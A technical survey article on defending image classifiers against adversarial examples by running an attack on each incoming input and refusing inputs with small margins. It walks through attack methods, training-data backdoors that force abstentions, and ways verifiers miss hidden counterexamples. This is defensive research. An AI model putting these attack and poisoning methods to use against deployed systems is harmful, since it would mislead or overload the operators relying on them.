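# Detecting adversarial inputs by attacking each input at inference time

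## Adversarial examples, robust models and the option to refuse

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model label it wrongly. The best-known cases are images. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives the example of stickers on a stop sign, which can make a vision system report a speed limit sign. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the problem to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed by work on spam filters in 2004 and on deep neural networks in 2013, and still considers it unsolved.

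One proposed defence runs an adversarial attack on each input as it arrives. Before the system releases an answer, the defender searches near the input for a point that the model labels differently, and withholds the answer if the search finds one.

### Distances, balls and margins

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. In CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, the inputs are colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and the list has ten labels, including airplane, cat, frog and truck. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, which give the red, green and blue values of every pixel.

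Defining a "slight" change requires a measure of distance, and *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes the usual ones. The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance between two images is the largest change to any single number, so an attacker with an L∞ limit may alter the whole picture, but no part of it by much. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common benchmark for CIFAR-10 allows an L∞ change of 8/255, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A red value of 120 out of 255 can then become anything from 112 to 128, and each of the image's other 3,071 numbers can change by the same amount. If the attacker changes every number by the full amount, the L2 distance is about 1.74. The usual L2 benchmark allows only 0.5, but the attacker may apply all of that to one number and change it by half its range.

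The points within distance ε of x form the ball of radius ε around x. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) defines a classifier as locally robust at x if it gives every point in that ball the same label as x. The margin of x is the distance from x to the nearest point with a different label, so local robustness at radius ε means that the margin is larger than ε.

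The margin is different from the probability a model assigns to its label, since a network can assign a label with near-certainty even when a tiny change to the image would produce a different one. A large margin also doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. A model that labels a cat picture and every nearby image "dog" is still locally robust at that picture.

The ball also only approximates the set of changes that would not alter a person's judgement. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered by up to 8/255. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly one image in ten. If that holds up, a model with human judgement would score about 90% on the benchmark, and a model that scored higher would be giving some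 images labels that people would reject.

### Attacking a model, and training against the attack

An attack is an optimisation problem. Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when the model does badly at giving input x its correct label y. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts x to raise the loss. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work. It repeats a single step:

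xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL holds one entry per input number, giving how fast the loss would rise if that number went up. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and α sets the size of the step. The projection Π then pulls any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. In their training runs Bartoldson and colleagues start from a random point in the ball and take ten steps of 2/255, enough to carry a pixel 20/255 away if the projection did not hold it at 8/255. (The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss. The loss itself climbs.)

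One explanation for why such small steps do so much damage treats the model's score as a weighted sum of the inputs. The best change under an L∞ limit of ε would then move every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, shifting the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Over thousands of inputs, that sum can be large even though each single change is invisible. Ian Goodfellow and co-authors proposed this "linear explanation", and *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) recounts it along with a later challenge to it. Deep networks are not linear, so the attack recomputes the gradient at every step.

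Projected gradient descent is a fast heuristic search that may miss a differently labelled point within the radius, whereas an exact search finds one whenever one exists. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the heuristic misses by starting it from 100,000 random positions around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence for their conjecture that other gradient methods would do little better. They also acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist that gradient methods would not find.

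Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, such as all changes of at most 8/255, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. In practice, the defender runs projected gradient descent on each batch of training images, then trains the model on the attacked images with their correct labels. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes nine times as much compute as a normal one.

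A model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which it gives the correct label at every point within a given radius of the input. Testers can't try every point, so they run strong attacks, usually a set of four called AutoAttack, and count the inputs that the model still labels correctly. If the attacks miss an input's adversarial examples, the published robust accuracy is too high.

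In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones, and reports that the most robust model on the 8/255 benchmark now has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy, so adversarial training still lowers accuracy on unmodified images by about six points. For about 18 in every 100 images, the robust model classifies the original correctly but can be made to misclassify it by a perturbation within the 8/255 limit. More computing power alone looks like a poor remedy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ operations with the methods then available, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

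### Refusing to answer

Those 18 images are the reason to consider a model that may decline to answer. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts most defences into three approaches: train the model to label adversarial examples correctly, clean the input before it reaches the model, or detect the manipulation and reject the input. A system that detects manipulation doesn't need to recover the right label. It flags the input, meaning it withholds the model's answer and either rejects the input or passes it to a slower judge.

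Refusing to classify an input is enough in many settings. Laidlaw and Feizi give the examples of a diagnostic model that requests further tests and a car that comes to a controlled stop or hands control to a person. Xu and colleagues add that the operator of an online service can identify a client who is sending adversarial inputs by detecting failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Classifiers with a reject option are much older than adversarial examples; *ATRO* (2020) traces them to work by Chow in 1957. In the two-label version, each refusal carries a penalty c between 0 and 1/2. Random guessing between two labels is wrong half the time, so if the penalty is 1/2 or more, the classifier might as well guess. If the penalty is zero, it can refuse every input without loss.

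With an attacker in the picture, the accounting has to say which refusals are free. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a definition that has become common. Write ⊥ for a refusal, x for a clean input with true label y, and x̂ for any version of x within distance ε. The robust risk with detection is

E[ max over x̂ of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

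where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. In words: the model succeeds on an input only if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every perturbed version, either gives the correct label or refuses. The risk is the share of inputs on which it fails.

Since f(x) = ⊥ also satisfies f(x) ≠ y, refusing a clean input counts as an error. Otherwise, a program that refused everything would have a perfect score. Laidlaw and Feizi guard against this by adding two error rates with an adjustable weight. The first is the share of clean inputs that the model mislabels or refuses, and the second is the share of inputs that an attacker can push to a wrong answer without triggering a refusal. A program that always refuses scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

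The common definition never penalizes a model for refusing a perturbed input, however tiny the perturbation. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this rewards models nobody would want to deploy. If a car's classifier refuses a faintly altered "speed limit 60" sign that it could have read, someone has to step in. They tested a method called CCAT on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with an attack radius of 0.4. It refused only 1.82% of clean test images and scored 75.50% under the common definition. But for 99.30% of the test images, it refused at least one version that differed by no more than 0.02, a twentieth of the radius.

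Their remedy is to count a refusal as an error only when the perturbation is within some fraction α of the radius. Setting α to 0 gives Tramèr's definition, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary robust risk, where refusing never helps. I see no good reason to prefer either extreme.

 The right choice depends on what a refusal costs where the model is in use.

### Why detection looked easier

Detecting an adversarial example seems easier than labeling it correctly, because a detector only has to establish that something is wrong with the image, not what it showed before the attack. Early results fitted this intuition. Metzen and colleagues attached a small second network to a classifier, trained it to tell attacked images from untouched ones, and reported that it worked "surprisingly well" even where people could see no difference. Xu and colleagues compared a model's output on an image with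 its output on a coarser copy. Their method caught 98% of attacks on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection, while flagging about 5% of legitimate images.

Those detection rates come from tests against attackers who did not know about the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who knows the defence and is bound only by the agreed limits on what an attacker may do. A detector is one more function of the input, so an attacker who knows it can search for an image that gets past both the classifier and the detector.

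Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, put ten detectors from seven papers through this test, including the one by Metzen and colleagues. All ten failed against an attacker with full knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six did much worse than their inventors believed, even against a strong attack that did not take the detector into account. The best detector measured how much the model's output varied under random changes to the network. It forced the attacker to make changes five times larger on CIFAR-10, but people still could not see them.

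These ten failures do not prove that detection is impossible, but they show that a high detection rate against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector is little evidence of security. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from natural images. They urged inventors of new detectors to attack their own work using everything they know about it, and to report false alarms alongside detections. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences, even though the inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty published defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. By then Tramèr, who re-examined 14 detectors in 2022, had also given a mathematical reason to distrust the intuition that detection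 is easy.

Most of the ten detectors looked for a trace that attacks leave in the image or in the network's internal activity, and an attacker who knows the trace can avoid leaving it. Laidlaw and Feizi instead used the margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the model labels differently. An attacker who may change an image only slightly will tend to produce an input with a small margin, while most ordinary inputs to an adversarially trained model should have larger ones. Computing the margin exactly is generally infeasible for a large network, so they attacked each incoming input. Their method searches within a chosen radius for a point with a different label and refuses to answer if it finds one. Marro and Lombardi later studied such a per-input check under the name Counter-Attack. To get past it, an attacker needs an input whose wrong label stays the same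 throughout the search radius, or one for which the defender's search fails to find a different label.

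## How attacking each input exposes manipulated ones

Counter-Attack adds one step between a classifier and its user. The operator chooses a measure of distance and a search radius ε in advance. When an input x arrives, the system does the following:

1. It runs the model on x and notes the label f(x).
2. It runs an untargeted attack on x, which is a search for a nearby point with any label other than f(x). (A targeted attack looks for one particular label.)
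3. If the attack finds such a point within distance ε, the system flags x. Otherwise it returns f(x).

Writing ⊥ for a flag, as before, the checked model g is

g(x) = f(x) if the margin of x is larger than ε, and ⊥ otherwise.

Suppose the model labels an incoming photo "truck". The defender doesn't know whether anyone has altered the photo or what label it had before, so the search can't aim for a particular label. The defender also lacks the correct label, which the attack in adversarial training needs. The search therefore raises the loss for the label the model just gave. Chen and colleagues do this with projected gradient descent, starting at the incoming image and moving away from "truck". If the search reaches a point that the model labels "automobile", the system withholds its answer. It shouldn't answer "automobile" instead, because the search may have found a third label unrelated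 to the original photo.

The check needs no examples of attacks, no retraining and no assumptions about what adversarial examples look like.

### Why an attack within the search radius fails

Suppose an attacker changes an input x by at most ε to produce x', which gets a different label. Distance is the same in both directions, so x is also within ε of x'. An exact search by the defender within ε of x' will therefore find x or another point with a different label from x', and the system will flag x'.

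This argument is the whole proof of the main guarantee in Marro and Lombardi. Formally, for every input x and every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, the checked model returns either f(x) or ⊥ on x'. The proof holds for any classifier and any method the attacker uses, and knowing about the defence does not help the attacker. The search must be exact, since a heuristic one may miss x.

A model that takes a single number as input shows which inputs the check accepts and which it refuses. In this example, the model labels negative numbers A and all other numbers B, and the defender searches within a radius of 1 of each input.

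| Incoming input | Where it came from | Region searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | An attacker moved −0.4 by 0.9 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Flag |
| −0.4 | Honest | −1.4 to 0.6 | Flag |
| −1.5 | Honest | −2.5 to −0.5 | Returns A |
| 1.1 | An attacker moved −1.5 by 2.6 | 0.1 to 2.1 | Returns B |

The check catches the attack that starts at −0.4, but it would have rejected −0.4 even without an attack. It can't distinguish a manipulated 0.5 from an unmanipulated one, because its result depends only on the input's value.

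The last row is also a counterexample to the theorem as printed in the conference proceedings, where Marro and Lombardi state that attacks with a radius "greater than or equal to" ε fail. Their proof covers only attacks with a radius of up to ε, and elsewhere in the paper they treat larger attacks as possible, though hard to compute. The wording looks like a slip, and "up to" is the correct reading.

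To move an input from −1.5 to an accepted B, the attacker has to cross the whole band of flagged inputs. For any input that would have passed, this takes a move of more than twice the search radius, which is why the defender in Tramèr's proof needs to search only half as far as the attacker can move.

The guarantee concerns the model's own label on x, which may be wrong. If the model labels a cat picture "dog" with a margin larger than ε, the theorem holds but the user still gets a wrong answer. If the margin is ε or less, an alteration of at most ε may change the label to the correct one, "cat", but the check would refuse the altered picture because the original, labelled "dog", lies within ε of it.

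The proof also requires a symmetric distance. The usual image distances are symmetric, but others may not be. Suppose that, for a spam filter, adding a word to an email counts as a distance of 1 and deleting a word as 5. An attacker limited to a distance of 10 can add ten harmless words to a spam message. A defender who starts from the altered message with the same limit can delete only two of them, so cannot get back to the original. *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* (Marro, 2022), a thesis with an earlier version of Counter-Attack, fixes this by reversing the direction in which the search measures distance. The defender then searches all the messages that an attacker could have turned into the incoming one within a distance of 10.

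### Attacks measured by a different distance

A defender has to choose one measure of distance, and an attacker may use another. Marro and Lombardi show that part of the guarantee still holds when the measures differ. If every change available to the attacker has length at most ε under the defender's measure, the original input still lies inside the ball that the defender searches, and the same proof applies.

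An attacker with an L∞ limit of t can change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to t, which gives an L2 distance of at most t × √3,072, or about 55.4t. For a search with an L2 radius of 0.5, this distance stays within the radius as long as t is at most 0.009, or about 2.3 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee therefore covers an attacker who changes every colour value by two steps, but not by three. Covering the standard benchmark of 8/255 would take an L2 radius more than three times as large.

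In general, let the defender search with the Lp distance on inputs of n numbers. Against an attacker who uses Lr, with p and r both at least 1, the guarantee holds for attacks of up to

- ε, if r is smaller than p;
- n^(1/r − 1/p) · ε, if r is larger than p (with 1/∞ read as 0).

(The printed corollary has "greater than or equal to" here as well.) The first case often covers little. An L∞ search with a radius of 8/255 covers L2 attacks of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, while the standard L2 benchmark allows 0.5, about sixteen times as much. A defender who wants to detect both kinds of attack can run two searches and flag the input if either finds a different label, but this takes more computation and flags more inputs.

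### False alarms

The guarantee doesn't cover how often the system refuses honest inputs. With an exact search, the system flags an honest input if and only if the model is not locally robust at that input. Marro and Lombardi note that a model that is locally robust everywhere would never trigger a flag, while one that is locally robust nowhere would trigger a flag on every input. For this reason, they present the check as a complement to adversarial training.

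The term "false positive" can mislead here, because they use it for a flag on an input at which the model is locally robust. Such a flag cannot occur when the search has found a differently labelled point. An operator would more naturally call any flag on an honest input a false alarm, including the flag on −0.4 in the number line example.

Published benchmark results show how common such false alarms would be. The check withholds a correct answer when a model labels an image correctly but not robustly, and the share of these images is the model's clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarially trained models, gives both figures for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues as the leader in mid-2026. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale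 Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported slightly higher scores for a model that is not on the leaderboard, with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy, a difference of about 21 percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.78 points |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10 points |
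| Bartoldson and colleagues (leader) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 points |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | 20.79 points |

Bunzel reports a robust accuracy of 75.28% for the most robust model, measured with only the standard set of attacks. A further attack lowered this to 73.10%, and RobustBench now ranks the model second. Additional attacks can only lower the measured robust accuracy, so an exact search would withhold at least as many correct answers as the table shows.

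On an ordinarily trained network, then, a check at this radius would reject practically every image that the model gets right. On the leader, it would reject about one in five unmanipulated images even though the model labels them correctly. It would also usefully reject some of the 6.32% that the leader gets wrong, bringing the total to between 20% and 26%, depending on how many of those lie close to a boundary.

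Under the common scoring rule, which counts refusing a clean image as an error, the check does not improve the score against attacks of up to 8/255. The leading model scores 73.71% with or without it. However, on the 20 images in 100 where an attacker could have obtained a wrong answer, the system now refuses to answer, whether or not anyone attacks. The check does improve the score against larger attacks, because with an exact search the score stays at 73.71% for changes of up to twice the search radius.

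A smaller search radius lowers the flag rate but gives less protection. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, measured a related trade-off with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that every point within the radius has the same label and abstains if it cannot. On handwritten digits, the certifier passed 97.2% of test images for an ordinarily trained network at an L∞ radius of 0.01, 51.9% at 0.03 and 3.5% at 0.05. For a network trained to make such proofs succeed, it still passed 94.8% at 0.05. The certifier abstains on some images where the model is locally robust, so an exact search would pass more of them. It is unclear how much of the steep fall is due to the network and how much to the certifier.

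A high flag rate on honest inputs also makes each flag weak evidence of an attack. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack, and that the check flags every attack and 20% of honest inputs. In a batch of 10,000, it will flag the one attack and about 2,000 honest inputs. A flagged input then has about a one in 2,000 chance of being an attack, which is only five times the chance before the flag. If the check flagged 1% of honest inputs instead, the chance would still be only about one in 100.

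Several flags from the same client are stronger evidence of manipulation than one. If each of an honest client's inputs has an independent 20% chance of being flagged, five in a row will be flagged about three times in 10,000. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because an honest client who photographs the same awkward object all day may be flagged every time.

### After a flag

The operator can reject a flagged input, pass it to a slower judge, ask the sender for more information (as Marro suggests), or keep it for later adversarial training.

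Lorenz and colleagues give a simple formula for the cost of a fallback. If the system abstains on a share a of its inputs, the average cost per input is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback.

They estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model, seconds instead of milliseconds. If the model takes 1 unit of time per input and a person takes 1,000, the average time per input is 201 units when 20% of inputs are flagged and 51 when 5% are. Human review takes up nearly all of that time in both cases. An automatic fallback is faster but usually less accurate than a person, so the system's average accuracy drops towards that of the fallback as more inputs are flagged. If the fallback is another neural network, an attacker may be able to fool it too.

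An attacker can also overwhelm the reviewers by sending many inputs that get flagged. Marro and Lombardi's theorem does not cover this, because under its definition an attack succeeds only if the altered input gets past the check. Forcing a refusal is much easier than getting a wrong answer accepted. On the number line, an attacker has to move −1.5 by more than 2.5 to get a wrong answer accepted, but only by 0.6, to −0.9, to make the system refuse. An attacker who is free to choose the inputs can just send unaltered pictures that lie near a boundary.

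A reviewer who spends five seconds on each picture can check 5,760 in an eight-hour day. The 2,000 false alarms from the earlier example would take less than three hours. If an attacker adds 4,000 flagged pictures a day, the total rises to 6,000, which is more than the reviewer can check, and the operator must hire more people, let inputs wait or reject some without review.

Lorenz and colleagues demonstrated a more elaborate version in which the attacker tampers with the training data. They added training images with a small white square in one corner and random labels, equal to 1% of the original data. For an adversarially trained network, the certifier passed 91.5% of normal digits at a radius of 0.02, compared with 92.1% when the network was trained on clean data. It passed only 15.7% of digits with the white square. A normal evaluation would show the operator nothing unusual, and the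 attacker could trigger the fallback at will. One of their examples is an app store that sends doubtful submissions to human reviewers. If the attacker hides the trigger in a popular software library, ordinary developers will unknowingly submit flagged apps, and the review queue will delay everyone's updates.

Systems that learn when to hand an input to an expert have a similar weakness. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) introduces two attacks that each sharply reduced the performance of existing methods.

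### Putting a price on refusals

Besides the fixed cut-off described earlier, up to which a forced refusal counts as an error, Chen and colleagues consider a cost that falls gradually as the change to the input grows. If r is the size of the change and ε' is the attack radius, refusing the altered input costs

(1 − r/ε')ᵗ.

Refusing an unaltered input incurs a loss of 1, the same as a wrong answer, and refusing one altered by the full attack radius incurs a loss of 0. The exponent t sets how fast the loss falls in between. At half the attack radius, the loss for a refusal is 0.25 if t is 2 and about 0.06 if t is 4. A system's total robust loss is the average, over all inputs, of the highest loss an attacker can force through either a wrong answer or a refusal.

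They also proved how a per-input check performs under a fixed cut-off. Suppose a two-label classifier refuses any input within a search radius ε of its decision boundary, an attacker can move an input by up to ε', and a refusal counts as an error only if the input was moved by at most αε'. To force a refusal that counts, the attacker must bring the input within ε of the boundary, so the input must start within αε' + ε of it. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker must move the input across the boundary and ε beyond it, so the input must start within ε' − ε of the boundary. Neither attack can work if the unchecked model labels the input correctly and the input is farther from the boundary than both of these distances.

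For example, if the attack radius is 8/255, the search radius is 2/255 and α is one half, both distances are 6/255. If the model labels every image correctly with a margin above 6/255, the checked system correctly classifies all images changed by up to 4/255, and either correctly classifies or rejects those changed by between 4/255 and 8/255. Without the check, an attacker could cause a wrong answer on any image with a margin between 6/255 and 8/255. A larger search radius would make it harder for an attacker to get a wrong answer accepted, but easier to force a rejection. This trade-off is unavoidable in the worst case, since Chen and colleagues show that for some data no other classifier with a rejection option could do better.

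They chose the flag rate first and derived the search radius from it. For CIFAR-10 they set the radius to 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, at which the system refused roughly 5% of the clean images that it labelled correctly. The search took ten steps of 0.001 each. They tested the system with separate attacks for forcing refusals and for obtaining wrong answers. One of the attacks that force refusals lowers the model's highest reported probability, because the defender's search should then easily find another label. The most effective attack for obtaining wrong answers looks for an image that has the same wrong label before and after the defender's search.

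The per-input check was compared with systems that refuse an image when the model's reported probability is low, tuned to refuse clean images at the same rate as the check. When refusing an image changed by up to 5% of the attack radius counted as an error, the best of these systems had a total robust loss of 0.500 on CIFAR-10 at an attack radius of 8/255. The check reduced the loss to 0.429, so an attacker could still cause a failure on about 43 images in 100. The loss stayed at 0.429 when the only refusals counted as errors were those of unaltered images, so refusals of slightly altered images accounted for almost none of the failures. At an attack radius of 16/255, twice what the networks had trained against, the check reduced the loss from 0.849 to 0.781.

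The check made a much larger difference on handwritten digits. The networks had been trained against attacks of radius 0.3. At radius 0.4, attacks succeeded on every test image against the adversarially trained systems that refused low-probability predictions, for a loss of 1.000. With the per-input check, the loss was 0.097. But at radius 0.3, with the gradual penalty for refusals set to t = 2, the check did worse than refusing on low probability, with a loss of 0.130 against 0.075. The check tends to refuse heavily altered digits, and at t = 2 the penalties for those refusals still outweigh the errors it prevents.

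## The search inside the check: solvers, heuristic attacks and bounds

The guarantee against attacks within the search radius holds only if the search never passes a fragile input, meaning one with a differently labelled point inside the radius. For Counter-Attack, Marro and Lombardi consider three kinds of search that differ in the errors they can make.

| Search | What it establishes | Can it flag a locally robust input? | Can it pass a fragile input? |
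|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Whether the margin exceeds the search radius | No | No |
| Heuristic attack | An upper limit on the margin | No | Yes |
| Bounding method | A lower limit on the margin | Yes | No |

Suppose an input has a margin of 6/255. The closest point with a different label that a heuristic attack finds might be 7/255 away, and a bounding method might prove that every point within 3/255 has the same label. A check that relies on the attack would correctly flag the input at a search radius of 8/255 but wrongly pass it at 6.5/255. A check that relies on the bound would correctly pass the input at 2/255 but wrongly flag it at 4/255. An exact search gives the right answer at every radius, but it is usually by far the slowest.

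### Exact search

Many image classifiers consist of layers of weighted sums, each followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses this structure to rewrite the search as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can take only whole values. The paper's tool, MIPVerify, passes the program to a standard commercial solver.

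Consider one ReLU with input v and output w, and suppose that v always lies between l (negative) and u (positive) when the image stays within the search radius. The following constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly:

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ u·a, w ≤ v − l·(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

If the switch a is 0, the first and third constraints force w to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force w to equal v. The program also lets each pixel value change by at most ε and requires some other label to score higher than the current one. Any solution is a point within the radius that the model labels differently. If there is no solution, the model is locally robust at that input.

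With k switches there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, and the general problem is NP-hard. But a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the ball needs no switch, so the solving time depends heavily on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs on handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.1. The first, trained to make proofs easy, needed 121 switches per image on average and took 3.5 seconds. The second, trained on adversarial examples, needed 546 switches and took 136 seconds, and for 3% of the images the solver had no answer after 20 minutes.

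Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255. But the network had little practical use because it mislabelled 73% of unmodified images.

An exact solver's result is guaranteed only for the arithmetic it models. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested MIPVerify on networks with hidden backdoors that exploit such details. The tool missed two versions of the backdoor completely and wrongly reported a robust accuracy of 97%.

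### How much a heuristic attack misses

Tjeng and colleagues also compared projected gradient descent with their exact solver on four networks that classify digits, all of the same design but each trained for a different radius. Their figures imply that, among the images each network labelled correctly, the attack missed 11% of the fragile ones at a radius of 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4. The attack was much more likely to miss when the margin was only slightly smaller than the radius, where a small overestimate of the margin is enough to turn a flag into a pass.

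Marro and Lombardi measured the overestimates and released the results as a dataset called UG100. They used 2,241 test images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they used three small network designs and trained each in three ways: normally, on adversarial examples, and on adversarial examples with additional steps that make exact solving easier. The 18 networks had between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. For every image and network, they ran projected gradient descent, five other published attacks and plain random noise, and kept the closest differently labelled point that any of the seven found. They then used MIPVerify to compute the true margin under the L∞ distance.

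The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, including test runs, or more than an hour of processor time for each of some 40,600 combinations of image and network. It took this long partly because UG100 needed the exact margin, whereas a per-input check only needs to determine whether the margin exceeds ε.

MIPVerify had up to two hours for each main run, but often could not confirm that it had found the nearest point. Marro and Lombardi excluded these cases, on average 11.95% of the MNIST examples and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 examples. For one normally trained CIFAR-10 network with only 11,330 parameters, they excluded 44%. The attacks may have done better or worse on the excluded images, whose true margins are unknown.

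They ran the seven attacks with two groups of settings. The "strong" settings put accuracy first. With the "balanced" settings, a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card could finish in about eight hours, or 0.7 seconds per image and network.

| | MNIST, strong | MNIST, balanced | CIFAR-10, strong | CIFAR-10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the margin | 4.09% | 4.65% | 2.21% | 2.04% |
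| Estimates within 1/255 of the true margin | 79.81% | 77.78% | 98.40% | 98.74% |
| R² | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

R² is the share of the variation in true margins that a straight-line fit to the estimates accounts for, so a value near 1 means the overestimates are very regular. The strong settings' extra computation made little difference, and on CIFAR-10 the balanced settings did slightly better.

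Using several attacks mattered more. The best single attack on MNIST, projected gradient descent, overestimated the margin by 10.98% with the strong settings. Dropping the random noise attack and the simplest gradient attack from the pool had almost no effect.

With the strong settings, the attacks overestimated margins by 1.4% to 2.1% on the normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, but by 3.1% to 4.4% on the adversarially trained ones. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the overestimate was 8.76%, and fewer than half the estimates were within 1/255 of the true margin. These larger errors matter because a defender would use the check with an adversarially trained model. On a normally trained model, the check flags nearly everything.

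### Correcting the estimate

Because the overestimates are so regular, a defender can correct for them. If the attacks find a different label at distance d, the corrected margin is

α₁·d + α₀

where the defender fits the two constants on images with known margins. For example, suppose that the attacks overestimate by 4%, the search radius is 8/255 and the nearest different label they find is at 8.2/255. Without a correction, the input passes. Dividing by 1.04 gives an estimated margin of about 7.9/255, so the corrected check flags it.

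A fit to the average would still overestimate the margin for about half of all inputs. Marro and Lombardi therefore also tried quantile regression, which lets the defender choose how often the corrected figure should be too high. When they aimed for 1%, the actual share on images not used for the fit was between 0.91% and 1.30% in 35 of 36 combinations of network and attack settings, and 4.14% in the other. Such a cautious correction misses fewer fragile inputs but causes more false alarms. It also removes the heuristic search's only guarantee, that a different label exists within the radius of every flagged input, because the system may now flag an input without having found one.

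The main limitation of UG100 is that it used ordinary test images, not ones altered to defeat the attacks. An attacker who knows the defence can look for an input on which all seven attacks fail, and a correction fitted to ordinary images may then be far too small. A 1% miss rate on test images therefore cannot be used to estimate the miss rate against an adaptive attacker.

Gradient attacks have known weaknesses that such an attacker could use. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) used a one-step gradient attack to estimate distances to the decision boundary. In networks they had trained for too long, points far from the boundary increasingly had gradients so small that the computer rounded many of them to zero. A gradient attack has no direction to follow from a point where the computed gradient is zero.

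There is also direct evidence that gradient attacks can miss differently labelled points. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on SoundnessBench, a set of 60 test problems, some with hidden counterexamples that projected gradient descent struggles to find. A simple entry that relied on this attack found none of them, while the competition's winner found 45. SoundnessBench's designers controlled the networks, which an attacker usually does not, so the result shows that such points can exist but not how common they are in a normal model.

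### Proving that no different label is nearby

A bounding method passes the whole ball through the network and calculates limits on the scores that any point in it could produce, whereas an attack tries points one at a time. If the current label's score stays above all the others within those limits, no point in the ball has a different label.

A network with one input shows how this works and why it can fail. Suppose the search covers inputs t from −1 to 1, and the lead of the current label over its only rival is

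1.5 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t).

The true lead is never less than 0.5, because at least one of the two ReLUs is always zero. The simplest bounding method computes a range for each ReLU separately, which here is 0 to 1. These ranges include the case where both ReLUs are 1, which would give a lead of −0.5, so the method can't rule out a different label. A check that used only this method would flag an input at which the model is locally robust.

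One remedy is to split the problem at t = 0. For t between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is always 0, so the lead is at least 0.5. For t between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is always 0, which gives the same bound, so the label never changes. This procedure, called branch and bound, calculates bounds, splits any case that remains undecided, and repeats. With enough splits it becomes an exact search, but the number of cases can double with every split.

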